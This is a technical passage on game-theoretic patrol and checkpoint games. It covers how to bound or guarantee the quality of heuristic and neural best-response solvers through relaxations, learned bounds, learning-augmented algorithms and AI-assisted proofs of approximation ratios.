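The RUGGED times were published in 2011, so a newer computer may explain part of the difference. SNARES also solved the game for the whole city, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, this took between 27 seconds and two hours, depending on the number of checkpoints.

SNARES stops only when the exact solvers confirm that neither player can gain more than 0.001, so the exploitability is at most 0.002 no matter how poor the heuristics are. The exact solvers can check any mixture, but they only have to check the last one for the proof to hold.

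The disadvantage is that at least one hard problem per player remains, with no useful bound on how long it takes. Stopping early is also less informative, because a heuristic reply does not give the bound on the value of the game that every exact reply in RUGGED gives. On one network with 50 junctions, RUGGED's bounds were within 1 per cent of the largest possible target value after 210 rounds, although the exact equilibrium took 310.

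If the exact solver is too slow, an approximation algorithm can do the final check and still guarantee the defender αv. In the checkpoint game, the defender's payoffs are losses, so the ratio applies to the losses that the checkpoints prevent. The greedy heuristic's ratio holds for every mixture of paths. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe prove that a defender who uses only this heuristic, against an exact attacker, does at least as well as one who plays optimally 63.2 per cent of the time and has no checkpoints otherwise. If optimal play loses 20 on average and the most valuable target is worth 100, the greedy defender's average loss is at most about 49.

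Multiplicative weights can also use a fast solver first. We choose a payoff w that we want the defender to secure, and accept the network's route in any round where it earns at least w. Otherwise we call the exact solver. If every round produces a route worth at least w, the earlier proof shows that a random choice among those routes secures the defender at least w − ε. When the network succeeds in every round, we get this guarantee without calling the exact solver. If the best route against some mixture earns less than w, the value of the game is below w, and we try again with a smaller w.

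### Bound the best reply without finding it

Solving a relaxation of the problem is faster and can sometimes replace the exact solver's proof that no better route exists. A relaxation loosens some of the problem's rules, so its optimum, U, is at least the payoff of the best route. If the oracle's route earns R, its error in that call is at most U − R. We can calculate this bound even if we know nothing about the oracle's general error, ε₁.

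In the three-target patrol game, no patrol covers more than two targets, so the best reply is never worth more than the sum of the attacker's two largest weights. At the false stop, where the attacker mixes A and C equally, this bound is 1. The oracle's route earns 1/2, so its error could be as large as 1/2. The measured exploitability was 0, but the true exploitability could therefore be as high as 1/2, and it is 1/2. If we then find route AC and continue to the equal mixture of all three targets, the bound falls to 2/3. The defender already secures 2/3, so this must be an exact equilibrium.

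We can also use a different attacker mixture to judge the defender's strategy. The value of the game is at most U for every mixture, so we can look for the mixture with the lowest U. Here the equal mixture has the lowest U, which is 2/3. The defender's strategy at the false stop secures 1/2, so it is at most 1/6 below the value. In a large game, we can make thousands of calls to a network and compute a bound only at the end.

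The gap can be large even when the oracle hasn't missed a route. If A and C are too far apart to patrol together, the defender can't do better than 1/2, but the bound remains 2/3. A tighter relaxation would have to take the distances into account.

A Lagrangian relaxation replaces a limit with a penalty. Suppose a guard has six hours for inspections that take 4, 3 and 3 hours and are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most the guard can achieve is 0.5. If we drop the time limit but subtract 0.1 for each hour used, the inspections are worth 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The best total is then 0.1, and adding back the penalty for six hours, 0.6, gives an upper bound of 0.7. The bound is valid because the penalty for any plan that fits into six hours is at most 0.6. A linear relaxation, which lets the guard do part of an inspection, also gives 0.7, since the guard can do all of the first inspection and two-thirds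 of the second.

For Max-Cut, the semidefinite relaxation leads to a similar bound. For a network with n nodes and m links, we choose any number yᵢ for each node i. Then

best cut ≤ m/2 + (sum of the yᵢ − nλ)/4

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a table that has a 1 for each linked pair, a 0 for each other pair, and the numbers yᵢ on its diagonal. A standard routine computes λ quickly. For the ring of five nodes with every yᵢ equal to 0, λ is about −1.618 and the bound is 4.52. A cut contains a whole number of links, so this proves that a cut of four is optimal.

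A neural network can choose the price or the numbers yᵢ. Every non-negative price and every choice of yᵢ gives a valid bound, so a badly trained network makes the bound loose but never false. The network can learn without solved examples, by making the bound as low as possible. Yau and colleagues derive similar bounds from the arrows that their Max-Cut network produces. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) also cites work that uses learned prices as a starting point for exact algorithms.

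These bounds hold for every mixture an opponent can produce, because we recompute them for each one. But they may be too loose to be useful for some mixtures, and the network may output poor prices for mixtures unlike those it was trained on.

### Build a bound into the network

In *Erdős Goes Neural*, Karalias and Loukas (2020) trained networks whose output proves something about the answer. The network gives each node a probability of being chosen. In a simple version for non-negative costs, the training loss is the expected cost of a random choice of nodes plus a penalty, such as 100, times the probability that the choice breaks a constraint.

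If the loss on some instance is 30, at least one choice has a combined cost and penalty of at most 30, because the values can't all be above their average. That choice must satisfy the constraints, since otherwise the penalty alone would be 100. To find such a choice, we decide the nodes one at a time and always take the option with the lower expected loss. The expected loss then never rises, provided we can compute it exactly at each step. Karalias and Loukas tested their approach on finding large groups of mutually linked nodes and on finding clusters in networks.

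The bound of 30 is valid for that instance, but the optimum might be 3. Similarly, in a game we can compute the loss for any mixture the opponent produces. That loss bounds how bad the answer is, but not how much worse it is than the best reply.

For Max-Cut, a simple addition guarantees an approximation ratio of one half. If the network's probabilities give a lower expected cut than tossing a coin for each node, we use the coin probabilities instead. Deciding the nodes one at a time then always cuts at least half the total link weight, and so achieves at least half the optimum, for every mixture of link weights.

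Karalias and colleagues avoid penalties by making the network's output an average of feasible solutions. Suppose a defender can cover any two of three targets, A, B and C, and the network outputs 2/3 for each target. The method splits this into the pairs AB, BC and AC, each with weight 1/3. During training, the network's score is the weighted average of the pairs' payoffs. Afterwards, the program returns the best pair, whose payoff is at least that average.

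They prove that this split takes polynomial time and needs few solutions, as long as an exact solver can quickly find the feasible solution with the largest total weight. Finding that solution is easy for a fixed number of cameras that can go anywhere, but for patrols with a distance limit it is the defender's best-response problem, so the method can't replace the oracle in that game. The method often beat other networks and heuristics in experiments on choosing a fixed number of items, with graphs of hundreds of thousands of nodes.

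The split is slow because it has to find its solutions one after another. In *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*, Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to produce many lists of weights at once. A solver turns each list into a feasible solution, and the program returns the one with the best true objective. They tested the method on problems including maximum coverage and Max-Cut, with graphs of up to millions of nodes. It guarantees a feasible answer but no approximation ratio. For coverage, we could add the greedy algorithm's answer to the candidates, which would guarantee at least 63.2 per cent of the optimum for every mixture.

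*HyCO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a hybrid solver in which a network trained by reinforcement learning starts the solution and a diffusion model finishes it. The reasoning is that a step-by-step solver makes larger errors as a route gets longer, while the diffusion model's task gets easier as less of the route remains. If the first network's expected error per step starts below the diffusion model's and later rises above it, switching when the two errors cross gives a lower expected total error than using either network alone.

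The proof assumes the errors behave in this way, and it compares averages. The best moment to switch also can't be observed on a single route, so HyCO uses warning signs such as uncertainty in the first network and disagreement between the two. HyCO outperformed both networks in tests on the travelling salesman problem, independent set and orienteering. But an average improvement gives no bound for the mixtures an opponent will choose.

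### Use the network's advice and limit the damage

A learning-augmented algorithm takes a network's prediction as advice, and its proof relates the quality of the answer to the quality of the advice. *CASP* uses the advice only to suggest parts of the problem to delete, and a program deletes only those it can prove are safe to remove. For example, if we already have a route worth 0.6, and a relaxation shows that no route through site X can be worth more than 0.55, we can delete X without losing the best route. If the remaining problem takes too long to solve, the program returns an approximation algorithm's answer.

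Li and Hai prove that the answer is never worse than the approximation algorithm's ratio allows, provided every deletion preserves an optimal solution and the remaining problem is solved exactly. This holds for every instance, and therefore for every mixture, however bad the predictions are. In their experiments on instances unlike the training data, unchecked deletions lost up to 26 per cent of the optimum, while checked deletions lost nothing. Bad predictions can still waste time, because the checker rejects the deletions they suggest, which leaves a larger problem to solve.

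In other methods, the ratio depends on the prediction. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) starts from a network's estimate of which legs belong to the optimal tour and builds a tour from a tree and a pairing, much as Christofides' algorithm does. Finding the best pairing is the slow part. A faster algorithm could be used instead, but it may return a pairing twice as long.

That can fail even if the prediction is perfect. Suppose the tree is the optimal tour without its longest leg, which makes up half the tour's length. If the fast pairing is twice as long as that leg, the total is 1/2 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.5 times the optimum. The paper's faster algorithm avoids this by keeping the longest predicted legs in the tree. The ratio then approaches 1 as the prediction error, η, approaches 0, and the imperfect pairing only affects how fast the ratio grows with η. But we can't calculate η without knowing the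 optimal tour, and an opponent may produce instances where η is large. If we also run Christofides' algorithm and keep the shorter tour, the ratio never exceeds 3/2.

*Neural Tractability via Structure* (Li, Chen and Guo, 2025) uses the shape of the graph instead. Its method, N-FPT, takes a neural network's complete solution and keeps the decisions at only a few nodes, chosen so that the rest of the graph is almost a tree. It then uses a table to find the best decisions for all the other nodes exactly. The table's size grows exponentially with how far the rest of the graph is from being a tree, but not exponentially with the number of nodes.

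They prove that N-FPT returns the best solution consistent with the network decisions it keeps. The result is therefore never worse than the network's own solution, and it is optimal if the kept decisions are part of some optimal solution. But a single bad decision can make the result far from optimal. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring and a hub is linked to all of them. The largest independent set has 50 nodes, but if the network selects the hub and N-FPT keeps that decision, the solution contains only the hub. N-FPT therefore guarantees no useful approximation ratio for the mixtures an opponent might produce.

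The measured gains were small. On one set of random graphs, N-FPT raised the average independent set from 286.46 nodes to 286.55. A version that repeatedly reconsiders some of the network's decisions raised the best of 20 attempts from 290.55 to 293.90. KaMIS found sets averaging 299.97 nodes.

### Ask an AI to prove the ratio

None of these methods proves anything new about the fast solver itself. AI systems can now help prove such results, at least for algorithms that people can write down.

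For example, *A 59/33 Cut-LP Guarantee for Matching Augmentation* (Alimi and Mömke, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for an existing algorithm without changing it. The problem is to add as few links as possible to a set of free links so that the network stays connected if any one link fails. Earlier work had shown only that the number of links the algorithm adds is at most about 2 − 4 × 10⁻⁸ times the lower bound from a linear relaxation. Alimi and Mömke, who used AI tools in formulating the theorems and proofs, lowered the proven ratio to 59/33, or about 1.79. Another algorithm has a better ratio of 13/8, but only relative to the true optimum, which we usually can't compute.

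Reddy's ratio for k-means++ is another example. Reddy developed the results jointly with AI agents, and the proof is computer-checked in Lean. For k ≥ 19 centres, the exact ratio is 2 + 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)). For ten centres, the upper bound has fallen from about 21.5 to 7.897. The theorem covers every set of equally weighted points. If an opponent's mixture weights some points more than others, we can represent the extra weight with several points placed almost on top of each other.

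Language models have also helped prove a better guarantee for the minimum spanning tree when it is used to connect places in the plane with the least total length. Adding junctions can make the network shorter than the tree, and the Steiner ratio measures how much shorter it can be. The best general lower bound on that ratio had been 0.824 since 1985, which meant the tree was at most 21.4 per cent longer than the shortest network. *Towards Solving the Gilbert-Pollak Conjecture via Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to propose geometric lemmas and raised the bound to 0.8559, which lowers the maximum excess to 16.8 per cent. This guarantee holds for any set of places with straight-line distances, but not necessarily for a mixture of maps.

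For k-median, which opens k depots to minimise total distance, AI helped improve the algorithm itself. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II* (2026) began with a ratio of 1.95 that people had proved for a special class of instances, and suggestions from GPT-6 Astra lowered it to 1.89. People produced the main proofs in the companion paper, *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (2026). Both papers mention concurrent work that achieves the best possible ratio, about 1.74.

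AI can also prove that a better guarantee is impossible. *Settling the Approximability of Submodular Facility Location* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found the first proof that no algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation ratio for submodular facility location if it can learn costs only by querying one set at a time. The authors and AI models then strengthened the result to a tight lower bound.

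AI systems might also prove approximation ratios for the heuristics that language models write. If a proof covered every choice of weights, the bound would hold for every mixture in a patrol game. For now, a trained routing network's answers need one of the checks above.
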